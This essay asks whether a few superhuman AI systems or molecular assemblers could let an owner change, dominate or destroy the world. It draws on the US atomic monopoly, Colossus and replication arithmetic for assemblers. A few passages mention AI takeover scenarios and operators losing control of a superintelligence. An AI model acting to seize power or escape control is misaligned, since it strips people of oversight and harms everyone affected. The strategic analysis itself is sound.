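# Would a Few Superhuman AI Systems or Nanotechnology Machines Change the World?

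## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some writers hold that a few superhuman AI systems or molecular nanotechnology machines, in a few hands, would be enough to change the world, and perhaps enough to let their owner rule it. A superhuman AI system is one that outperforms the best people at most intellectual work. Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical form of manufacturing that builds products by placing atoms or molecules in programmed positions. Both would then be exceptions, since most technologies change the world only after people have built them in large numbers. The first telephone was of little use until other people had telephones too, and cars reshaped cities only once millions of households owned one and governments had built roads for them.

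In *Tech in Far View*, the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts the claim, uses a steam-powered vehicle of 1672 to illustrate how technology usually develops. Someone who saw it, he writes, might have imagined that the first nation with cheap, capable cars could conquer the world, since it could build tanks and troop transports and outmaneuver its enemies. In fact, cars gradually became cheaper, better and more numerous, and there was no day when one nation suddenly had vastly better cars than the rest. The claim is that such a day could come with superhuman AI or nanotechnology.

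The idea is decades old, and people still hold it. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes a version by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that combines the two technologies. Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things far faster than people could, and to develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally exotic, a year or two into the process.

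### The two technologies

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of the 1986 book that made molecular nanotechnology widely known, K. Eric Drexler contrasts molecular technology with what he calls bulk technology. Bulk technology, which includes everything from flint tools to silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers at once, while molecular technology would handle them individually and precisely. Its central machine is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that guides chemical reactions by positioning the molecules and could build many different structures, including copies of itself. The ribosome in living cells is loosely similar, but it builds proteins according to instructions from the cell's genes and can build little else.

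The claim about a few machines depends on some part of the system being able to copy itself. That part could be the assembler or a nanofactory, a fixed factory of many molecular fabricators that makes large products and can make another factory. Not every assembler would have to copy itself. The Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* uses a separate term, replicator, for any system that can make copies of itself from raw materials and energy, and defines a limited assembler as a device that can make only certain products.

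The word "nanotechnology" does not always refer to self-copying machines. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, part of a 1990 magazine debate with Drexler, the journalist Simson Garfinkel found that the director of a Cornell laboratory used it for very fine chip-making and a chemist at MIT used it for synthesizing complex organic molecules. Both activities existed at the time, and neither involves such machines.

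A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is not superhuman AI, because the definition requires outperforming people at most intellectual work. Writers use the term superintelligence when the margin over people is very large. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one but much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. The distinction matters for how much a few machines could do. Vinge doubted that speed alone could make up for a lack of quality, since a dog's mind that ran through a thousand years of dog life might never arrive at one human insight.

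The usual reason for expecting AI to pass quickly from the human level to something far beyond it comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, excerpted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. That condition appears in the fuller passage quoted by Vinge.

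### What "a few machines" can mean

"A few machines" can mean few designs, such as one AI model or one working blueprint for an assembler; few physical installations, such as a handful of data centres or a single laboratory; or few owners, whether companies, governments or individuals. It cannot mean the total number running, because Cotra's agents form a vast population and Drexler's assemblers would number in the billions.

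These counts differ most for AI. Mateusz, in an essay at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, notes that a developer can easily run many copies of one AI system and that the copies can think much faster than people. Suppose a company runs one model as 100,000 copies, each working ten times as fast as a human employee. The company has one design and one owner, and the hardware may all be in two or three buildings, yet the copies do the work of a million people. The number of models is therefore almost useless for estimating how much work they do. The buildings also contain many thousands of chips, so whether the hardware is "few" depends on whether one counts data centres or chips.

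The number of assemblers would start small and then grow. In Garfinkel's summary, engineers would need to build only one assembler, because it would build the rest. One assembler would be slow to make anything bigger than a fly speck, but billions working together could make almost anything. They would all share one design, and they may all have the same owner for a while.

For both technologies, then, the claim is that the path from the first working machine to an enormous amount of work is short and requires few people. The number of owners matters for power, while the size of the effect depends on how many copies there are and what each can do.

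### Changing the world, dominating it, destroying much of it

Changing the world means widely and permanently altering how people live, work or govern themselves. This definition leaves open who is in charge afterwards, so a person can expect the change without expecting any one group to take control. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, an early manifesto in favour of creating greater-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky (2000) expected the change to be total but rejected the idea that the first group to develop the technology would control everything. His personal opinion was that such large forces would affect all human beings in the same way, and that differences between groups would hardly matter.

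Dominating the world is a different outcome. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of advantages, technological and other, sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz stresses that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to impose the political result it wanted. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

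Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower test than "complete world domination", which is hard to check for in practice. An actor passes if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own, and if it is politically plausible that it would do so. Bostrom treated having the advantage and being willing to use it as separate matters, but Pimpale includes willingness in the test because a weapon its owner would never fire gives little control over anyone. The same weapon might therefore be decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy.

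Destroying much of the world may be easier than ruling it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduced the term *major strategic advantage* for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which he defined as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. Sotala writes about an AI that acts against people, but the threshold applies equally to a human owner. An attacker who wrecks a civilisation and dies with it would meet this threshold without ruling anyone. Sotala also notes that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could do enormous harm without superhuman intelligence.

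Present-day writing on AI separates these outcomes in roughly this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, treats takeover by an AI, takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, and new destructive technologies as separate risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of human work without overturning the balance of power between states, which would change the world without giving it a new ruler.

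### Five assumptions

The full version of the claim, in which one owner ends up dominant, rests on five assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

The claim assumes that the machines can multiply quickly. For an AI model, this means copying software onto computers that already exist or can be built soon. Assemblers would copy themselves, at a speed set by the doubling time, which is how long the system takes to double its numbers or capacity. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion, so the whole process is short if each doubling is short.

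They are also far better than what other people have, though not necessarily in every respect. Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous with a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, and that how good it would need to be at them depends on the defences at the time. Better network security, for example, would make cyberwarfare harder.

The next assumption is exclusivity, which means that rivals cannot match the machines for long enough. This depends on lead time, or how far the first developer is ahead of the next in calendar time. Good's feedback loop could turn a small lead into a large one. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the gap between the leader and everyone else only grows once AI systems do most AI research. For Pimpale, exclusivity depends on how fast AI improves. If an AI goes from human level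 to strongly superintelligent in hours or weeks, the first developer has no close rivals, but if this takes months or years, several projects may be making the same progress at once with no large gap between them.

The fourth assumption is that bottlenecks don't delay the effects of the machines' output. A bottleneck is a slow or scarce input that limits the whole process, such as laboratory experiments, chips, electricity or official permission. A superhuman AI might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but its owner would still have to build the weapon, test it and fit it into an existing army. Pimpale lists the need for these steps among the standard objections to the idea of a decisive advantage. The dominance doctrine's answer is that AI could itself ease some of these bottlenecks, for example by speeding up chip design and production.

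An owner can exploit a lead only if it lasts longer than the total time needed to multiply the machines and for their output to take effect. A six-month lead, for example, is ample if this takes three months but of little use if it takes three years.

Finally, the claim assumes that nobody stops the owner in time. Rival states, the owner's own government or the owner's staff might do so. Between nuclear powers, the main obstacle is mutually assured destruction, in which a country that strikes first can expect unbearable retaliation. Pimpale reasons that for an advantage to be decisive, the victim's leaders must be unable or unwilling to order a second strike, the victim's weapons must not survive the first one, or the retaliation must do no harm that the attacker cares about. Rivals may also attack or sabotage a project before it yields anything.

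How much of this list an outcome needs varies a good deal.

| Assumption | Changing the world | Dominating it | Destroying much of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast multiplication | Needed, unless other people can copy the output itself | Needed in most versions | Needed only if the weapon works by numbers |
| Great superiority | Over existing tools | Over every serious rival | Over the defences against one kind of attack |
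| Exclusivity | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| No slow bottlenecks | Needed for fast change; otherwise the change comes later | Needed within the lead time | Needed for the attack alone |
| Nobody stops the owner | Needed only in the sense that nobody stops all owners | Needed, and for as long as the domination lasts | Needed until the attack |

The outcomes differ most clearly in how they depend on exclusive ownership. If ten companies own equally good superhuman systems, none of them can use those systems to dominate the others, but the world may change faster than it would if only one company had them. Destruction may even become more likely as the number of owners grows, since only one of them has to attempt it.

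Domination by an owner also requires that the owner stay in control of the machine. Amadori and colleagues say this is where the dominance and extinction doctrines differ. Proponents of both expect AI of overwhelming power, but they disagree about whether its operators could control it. Vinge took the pessimistic view early. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

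### Two kinds of spread

The "spread" of a technology can mean diffusion to rivals, in which the ability to build it passes from its first developer to others, or adoption, in which firms, governments and households start using it.

A technology can be adopted almost everywhere even if the ability to build it hardly spreads. Airlines all over the world fly large passenger jets, but Boeing and Airbus build most of them. The ability to build can also spread without wide adoption. Britain and France built a supersonic passenger jet together and the Soviet Union built another, but very few airlines ever flew either.

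Exclusivity depends on how quickly the technology spreads to rivals. Secrecy, patents, export controls and the difficulty of the technology slow that spread, while spies, departing employees and published papers speed it up. Adoption is one of the bottlenecks, and it depends on price, regulation, habit and whether the technology fits the customer's other equipment. An owner seeking domination could be the technology's only user, but an owner who wants to change the world by selling something needs adoption and may have to wait for many customers to rearrange how they work.

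## The first atomic bombs and the Colossus codebreaking computers

During the Second World War, the American and British governments each built a few extraordinary machines in secret. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, and for most of that time it had fewer than fifty. By the end of the war, Britain had ten Colossus computers, which helped its codebreakers read messages between Hitler's headquarters and his senior generals. The bombs are the closest historical test of whether sole ownership of a few machines leads to domination. Colossus is more useful for understanding how a few machines can have large effects, since nobody expected it to let Britain dominate other countries.

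### How many bombs there were

In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He had drafted the 1946 law that put atomic weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and he complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the number. The United States had 170 bombs that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

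| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Total explosive yield (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4,190 |

The totals leave out nine bombs that the government retired in 1948 and 1949. *The Evolution of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Design* (Germain, 1991) notes that stockpile figures from these years are usually for 30 June, although the figure of two bombs for 1945 is probably for the end of December. Some counts are higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949, but its count also stays low until 1948 and then rises steeply.

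During the war, the army had planned to build bombs faster than this. In July 1945 officials in Washington sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a forecast of perhaps three bombs in September and, they hoped, seven or more in December. The historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces it in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). Those two months alone would have produced ten bombs, one more than the country had in the middle of 1946. After the war many of the scientists went home, Congress argued over who should own the factories, and technical trouble threatened to shut part of the plutonium works at Hanford. Norris, Cochran and Arkin attribute the slow growth to scarce materials and laborious production methods. The rise in 1948 came as Los Alamos was testing new designs that promised more powerful bombs in larger numbers.

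None of the 13 bombs of 1947 was ready to drop because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States had no assembled bombs. The historian James Abrahamson explains why crews could not store them assembled. The standard model, Fat Man, had a ball of plutonium surrounded by 64 blocks of high explosive, which compressed the plutonium when they went off. Heat from the plutonium would have begun to soften the inner explosives within hours, so crews had to insert the plutonium late. The batteries took 24 hours to charge and needed recharging after three days, and crews had to remove the outer casing to reach them. The polonium in the part that started the chain reaction lost half its strength about every four months.

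During the war, a team of scientists needed about a week to assemble an atomic bomb. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, that in an emergency, gathering and training an assembly crew would take longer than producing the parts. Groves had already started training army officers to do the job, and they cut the time from days to hours. They held their first large exercise in November 1947, more than two years into the American monopoly on atomic bombs. They flew the parts of six bombs to an airfield in Utah, finished assembling them there and handed them to bomber crews. The crews dropped one without its plutonium, and the high explosive went off at the right height.

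### From the stockpile to a target

*Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts only 22 B-29 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb in 1947. The B-29 could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back, so any attack depended on overseas bases, and Air Force leaders privately accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. They were also unsure what to bomb. By 1947 the Air Force had a list of more than 5,000 possible targets, about 4,000 of them Soviet industrial sites, but many could not be located or were no longer worth attacking. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and much of its information came from interviews with German and Japanese veterans who had fought there.

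Secrecy made the planning worse. A 1947 war plan called Broiler assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven bombs to Moscow, and its planners assumed at least 100 would be available. The Atomic Energy Commission, which kept the bombs and told the military little about them, had barely 50 in June 1948. The head of the Navy, Admiral Louis Denfeld, said his service had "honest and sincere misgivings" about whether unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences. Denfeld had the Navy's budget to protect from the Air Force, but Battle thinks his doubts were largely justified.

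These shortages eased only at the end of the period. Germain counts 264 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs on 1 July 1950, about twelve times Battle's figure for 1947. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States did not clearly pass either part of Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage, since both its ability and its willingness to stop its rivals were in doubt.

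The Soviet army was the main military obstacle. Battle gives its strength in 1948 as 175 divisions, with another 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 American and western European divisions. American planners expected that, without a devastating atomic response, it would reach the Rhine within a day and then occupy the whole continent except Scandinavia. A president who threatened Moscow therefore put western Europe at risk, and bombing Soviet factories would not quickly stop an army that was already advancing.

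Estimates of how many bombs victory would require far exceeded the number available. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123, and ideally 466, to destroy the Soviet capacity to wage war. Groves replied in the War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945) that the number was excessive, because a city could be put out of action without being totally destroyed. Abrahamson reports a later estimate of about 400. By the Department of Energy's count, the stockpile passed 123 in 1949 and 400 in 1951.

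Even a large attack might not have won the war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the 1949 Harmon Report, a military study of the likely effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The report predicted the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but no collapse of public morale, and warned that the bombing might unite the population against the United States. Japan's surrender after two bombs is a poor guide because Japan had already lost its navy and most of its shipping, and the Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week.

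Some Americans wanted to strike anyway. Gentile finds support for preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it becomes dangerous, among generals, admirals and at least one Secretary of the Navy. In 1947 the evaluation board for the Bikini atomic tests recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House with those passages bracketed for the president's attention. Preventive war never became policy, and when General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, publicly called for it in 1950, the Air Force removed him.

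President Harry Truman was a large part of the reason. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, his defence secretary asked him to give the military custody of the bombs. Wellerstein, drawing on the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, reports that Truman told the assembled officials, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Truman turned the request down two days later. But that autumn he assured military leaders that he would use the bomb if he had to, though he prayed he never would.

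### Quester's question

In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester asks why the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop other countries from getting the bomb, either by threats or by preventive war. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's answer is that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. But using the monopoly this way had respectable supporters. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually on the left, was willing to see a threat of one-sided atomic war carried out if it prevented a later war in which both sides had the bomb.

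People who think the monopoly could have been decisive have a good reply to the stockpile figures, which describe a country that had chosen not to exploit its lead. If Truman had decided in 1945 to keep the monopoly by force, the factories would have stayed on a wartime footing, the scientists might have stayed at Los Alamos, and the Air Force would not have scrapped so many of its planes. The United States also needed only enough bombs to make the Soviet government give in and admit inspectors, not enough to destroy the country.

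The July 1945 forecast supports the first half of this reply. At seven bombs a month, the United States could have had more than 150 by the end of 1947 instead of 13, so the small stockpile was in considerable part a result of policy. The second half is much weaker. It assumes that a government which had just survived the German invasion would surrender to a few dozen bombs, and the Harmon Report gives little reason to think so. After a victory, the United States would also have had to keep inspecting every country with uranium and competent physicists permanently. Quester himself judged that a preventive war would have been much less than a permanent solution. The case shows that to achieve domination, the United States would have needed many more bombs, soon, and a willingness to kill on a huge scale that its government did not have, though it does not prove that a few bombs could never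 have been enough.

### How long the lead lasted

Few people close to the project expected the American monopoly to last. In April 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, Stimson warned Truman that the United States almost certainly could not remain the only country with the bomb indefinitely. TIME's *Atomic Age* reported that Sir James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, said in 1945 that any nation with the raw materials could make one in five years without American help. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years.

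The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. American experts had expected it no earlier than 1952 and probably later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Chadwick's forecast was the closest, although it assumed no help from the United States and the Soviet programme had some. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and their first device was nearly a copy of Fat Man. Hiroshima had also shown publicly that a bomb was possible. Stalin gave the work the highest priority. After Hiroshima he told his scientists to supply atomic weapons in the shortest possible time, saying that the balance of power had been destroyed.

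The American lead lasted about four years, which was too short to build the 400 or so bombs that planners thought necessary. The stockpile reached that size about two years after the Soviet test. *TIME* had also argued in 1945 that outproducing everyone else would mean little once 500 bombs were as decisive as 50,000. A rival could end the American advantage with a smaller stockpile, as long as it had enough bombs to retaliate. The ability to retaliate is still the basis of nuclear deterrence.

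### What the bomb changed while numbers were small

The bomb changed how governments behaved from the first test onward, although it did not let the United States dominate the world. Truman was at the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill when he read the full report of that test, and Churchill found him "a changed man", much firmer with the Russians. In September 1945, when the United States had material for only one or two bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he did not stop stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket".

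The threats did not achieve much. During the monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Truman answered the blockade with an airlift and sent B-29s to Britain, but Air & Space Forces Magazine describes these as non-nuclear. It is hard to say what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the bomb. American planners at the time doubted that he wanted a major war soon, partly because of the destruction his country had just suffered.

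The effects on American policy are easier to trace. In 1946 the Army Air Forces formed the Strategic Air Command to carry out long-range bombing, and from then on every major war plan opened with an atomic air offensive. Gentile stresses that the plans were otherwise conservative. Planners treated the bomb as a more powerful version of the weapons used against Germany and Japan, to be used against oil, transport and arms factories, and they meant the plans more to win a war than to deter one. The bomb also made it easier to keep conventional forces small. Defence Secretary James Forrestal called it a calculated risk to spend money on Europe's economic recovery and rely on sea power, industry and sole possession of the bomb for protection.

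In September 1948 Truman tacitly approved a policy paper, NSC-30, that reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. NSC-30 argued against promising restraint, on the grounds that the slightest Soviet doubt about American willingness to use the weapons would invite an attack. Secrecy about the size of the stockpile also helped deter an attack, because Stalin could not safely assume that the Americans had only a dozen bombs. For a while, most of the American government did not know the number either.

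### Colossus

The German army used two different kinds of cipher machine. With the better-known Enigma, operators enciphered a message letter by letter and then sent it in Morse code. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park attacked Enigma with electromechanical machines called bombes, and had about two hundred by the end of the war. For its most important links, between the high command and the commanders of army groups, the army used Lorenz machines, which were attached to teleprinters and enciphered text automatically as the operator typed. The British called Lorenz "Tunny" and used Colossus to attack it.

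A teleprinter represents each letter as five on-or-off signals. The Lorenz machine had twelve wheels. Ten of them produced a second stream of signals, called the key, which the machine added to the message. A receiving machine with the same settings added the same key again, which cancelled the first addition. Five of the ten wheels moved at every letter. The other five moved together, but the remaining two wheels sometimes held them still. In August 1941 a German operator broke the rules by sending a long message twice on the same settings with small changes. This mistake allowed John Tiltman to recover the text and the key. The mathematician Bill Tutte then deduced the whole structure of the machine from the key, although nobody in Britain had seen one.

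Tutte also found a statistical method of attack. The irregular wheels often stood still and German text has regularities, so comparing each letter with the next left a faint trace of the five regular wheels. If a codebreaker tried the right starting positions for two of these wheels and removed their contribution, dots came up slightly more often than crosses in the result. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which gave 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations to try. Each required a count over thousands of letters, which made the search too much work to do by hand.

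Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, designed Colossus to do the counting. It used about 1,600 electronic valves, although many engineers then thought so many could never work together reliably. It read the intercepted message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters per second, generated the wheel patterns electronically and printed the positions that scored well. Linguists and codebreakers worked out the irregular wheels largely by hand, and operators then typed the message into a replica of the German machine to obtain the text. The first Colossus began work in February 1944 and a faster model on 1 June, five days before the Normandy landings.

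The Germans had once left the patterns on their cipher wheels unchanged for a month or more, but by August 1944 they were changing them every day, and the codebreakers needed more Colossus computers to keep up. By the end of the war, about 550 people and ten of the computers had deciphered some 63 million characters.

The messages came from the top of the German army and were often long. They contained orders, assessments of Allied intentions, and reports of strength and supply from France, Italy and the Eastern Front. In March 1944 the codebreakers began to read messages between Berlin and the German command in the west. Together with other sources, these messages helped the Allies judge where the German divisions were and whether the Germans believed the Allied deception that the landing would be near Calais.

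Popular accounts exaggerate the role of Colossus. It did not break Enigma, and Alan Turing did not design it, though he had devised an earlier hand method against Tunny. Codebreakers read the Tunny messages that warned of the 1943 German offensive at Kursk before Colossus existed. Flowers said long afterwards that a courier handed General Eisenhower a decrypt on 5 June 1944 that persuaded him to launch the invasion, but the records show that Eisenhower based his decision on the weather forecast.

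Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who led the official history of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. His estimate covered all the high-grade intelligence known as Ultra, though people sometimes credit Colossus with those years. Ultra included Enigma, which mattered more in the Atlantic and North Africa. By February 1944, when Colossus began work, the Allies had won in both places and the Soviet army had turned the war in the east. Another objection to the estimate is that the United States would have had atomic bombs in August 1945 however slowly the armies advanced. Colossus was valuable in the last fifteen months of the war in Europe, but nobody has found a convincing way to measure how much it contributed.

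Colossus's effect depended on armies, navies and air forces already in the field. A decrypt about a weak point in the German line was useful because nearby divisions could attack it. Its effect also depended on secrecy, because the Germans could have changed the cipher or stopped using it if they had found out. The Allies therefore shared Ultra intelligence with few officers and generally required commanders to have another plausible source, such as a reconnaissance flight, before acting on it. After the war, the British government dismantled most of the machines and kept their existence secret until the 1970s. By then others had developed electronic computing openly and gradually, and Yudkowsky has remarked that computing never had a "Manhattan moment".

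### Numbers, delivery and secrecy

Ten Colossus machines were enough because they produced information, and the means of using it already existed. The United States had to create the means of delivering the atomic bomb as well, and for several years the bombers, bases, assembly crews and maps were about as scarce as the bombs. A superhuman AI that advised a functioning army or company would resemble Colossus. If it designed a new weapon instead, its owner would be closer to Groves's position in 1946.

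The United States had to reveal the atomic bomb to benefit from it, because a bomb cannot frighten anyone who does not know it exists. Revealing it also showed every rival that such a bomb could be built. Colossus, by contrast, had to stay secret, because a codebreaking machine loses its value when the enemy learns of it. Britain kept Colossus hidden for thirty years, but only by giving up most of what the machine might have done for British industry.

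Neither machine could make copies of itself. Each additional Colossus took skilled engineers and well over a thousand valves, and each additional bomb took plutonium or enriched uranium from huge plants whose output did not depend on how many bombs already existed. If the two bombs of 1945 could have doubled their number every three months, eight doublings would have produced 512 by the end of 1947. The United States had 13 that year and did not pass 500 until 1952.

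## The first molecular assembler

Unlike the atomic bomb or Colossus, an assembler could build another assembler. In 1986 Drexler argued that this ability would have major military consequences. Nobody has built an assembler, so the case is still hypothetical apart from some physics, many calculations and a few recent laboratory results.

### Drexler's argument

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine that needs 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself from chemicals in a bottle. Because every copy also builds copies, the number doubles 36 times in ten hours and passes 68 billion. If only the original built copies, it would make 36 in that time. The growth stops when the chemicals run out, but an owner who could keep supplying them would have an abundance of assemblers within days.

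These assemblers would also need few rare materials, since they would work mostly with common elements such as carbon. A program would control where each molecule goes, so the same machines could build computers, engines or weapons. Drexler wrote, however, that they would not be able to build everything that could exist.

Engineers could also prepare for the first assembler. Molecular parts would obey physical laws that scientists already know well, so a team could design products and test them on computers before anyone had a machine able to make them.

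Drexler concluded that the first state to have assemblers could quickly create a decisive military force without first opening mines, building an industry or training a large workforce. He also concluded that a single speck of replicators, made of ordinary elements, could in principle destroy all life, whereas devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of exotic hardware. He described tough artificial "bacteria" that might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, and he warned, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

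The two conclusions depend on different kinds of machine. A state could keep its assemblers in tanks, supply them with prepared chemicals and control what they did, whereas a replicator that consumed the biosphere would have to survive outdoors and run on whatever it found there. Drexler wrote in 2006 that he had explained in the original book why sensibly designed assemblers would depend on special materials and be harmless, but that popular culture had focused on the other kind.

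### How one machine becomes many

A single assembler would be almost useless by itself. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that a fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram of material. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so it would take about 1.6 billion years to make, and a kilogram would take about 1.6 trillion.

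Output would grow much faster if a fabricator could copy itself. A solid diamond cube 200 nanometres wide, roughly the size of the fabricators that Phoenix had in mind, contains about 1.4 billion atoms. At a million atoms a second, a fabricator would finish it in 23 minutes. If each finished cube were itself a working fabricator, the number of fabricators would double every 23 minutes. A kilogram of diamond holds about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ such cubes, or 2⁵⁵, so the fabricators would together weigh a kilogram after 55 doublings, which would take 21 hours.

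| Time for one doubling | One gram (45 doublings) | One kilogram (55 doublings) | A thousand tonnes (75 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11 hours | 14 hours | 19 hours |
| 1 hour | 1.9 days | 2.3 days | 3.1 days |
| 3 hours | 5.6 days | 6.9 days | 9.4 days |
| 1 day | 45 days | 55 days | 75 days |
| 1 week | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months |

The doubling time matters far more than the quantity the owner wants or the number of machines at the start. A project that began with a thousand assemblers instead of one would save only about ten doublings, or ten hours if each took an hour. One assembler is therefore nearly as useful as a thousand if it can copy itself quickly, and without fast copying even a thousand would be of little use. A machine that could make most but not all of its own parts would have to wait for people to supply the rest.

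Very little would be visible for most of this time. With daily doubling, the project would have less than a gram of material after six weeks and a kilogram two weeks later.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, notes that the fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, which would put them near the top of the table. Drug companies grow bacteria in tanks because they multiply so quickly. Having the first such tank did not let any country dominate the others, because bacteria need particular temperatures and food and can build little except more bacteria and the substances that cells make. Drexler's argument therefore depends at least as much on assemblers being able to build almost anything as on their being able to multiply.

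### A factory that builds factories

A kilogram of separate assemblers would be a powder. To make something large enough to pick up and use, their owner would have to combine the work of an enormous number of these microscopic machines. Chris Phoenix, who directed research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit, designed a nanofactory to do this.

In Phoenix's design, each fabricator stays in a fixed place and makes one block about its own size, 200 nanometres wide. Simple machinery presses eight of these blocks together into a cube twice as wide, then presses eight of the larger cubes together, and so on. Nineteen rounds produce a cube 10.5 centimetres wide. The blocks can contain motors or computers, and a finished product can unfold, so it may end up bigger than the factory that made it. Because all the fabricators work at once and joining the blocks takes little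 time, a production cycle lasts about as long as one fabricator needs to make one block.

Phoenix put that at three hours. He started from a design by Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, for an assembler that needed 28 hours to place a billion atoms, and assumed that better control could make the same mechanisms run ten times faster. He called the result "plausible, though not defensible". A factory about a metre wide and weighing a little over nine kilograms could then make up to four kilograms of product per cycle and duplicate itself in three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. In 2006 Drexler similarly estimated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in hours or less.

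Getting from one assembler to the first full-sized factory would take longer. Each small system builds a successor with twice its capacity. According to Phoenix, the first 12 doublings take two cycles each and produce 4,096 fabricators. These take three cycles to build a production module, which has its own computer and some spare fabricators to replace those that background radiation damages. Another 44 doublings, at five or more cycles each, produce the 18 trillion modules of the complete factory. The total is 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days.

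Phoenix acknowledges that 40 days is a minimum, possible only if every design works the first time and the simulations are reliable. A week of repairs at each of the about 60 device sizes along the way would add more than a year. Phoenix thinks long delays are unlikely, because most of the sizes repeat the same plan and engineers could rebuild a failed device within hours. He therefore disputes Kaehler's earlier argument that the need to test each new product would prevent any sudden jump in technology.

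Phoenix's larger assumption is that the 40 days begin with a self-contained fabricator that already works reliably under computer control and can build a machine as complex as itself from simple chemicals. He argues that development might go quickly from there, but almost all of the dispute about molecular nanotechnology is over whether anyone can make that first machine.

Electricity would soon slow the growth. A factory running at full speed draws about 200 kilowatts, so 150,000 of them would use about as much electricity as Britain does on average. One factory would become that many after 17 doublings, which take about a week. Together they would make 4,800 tonnes of products a day, less than a large steelworks makes. Whether that could decide a war depends on the products. That much steel plate would add little to a great power's industry, but the same weight of one-kilogram drones would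 be nearly five million a day.

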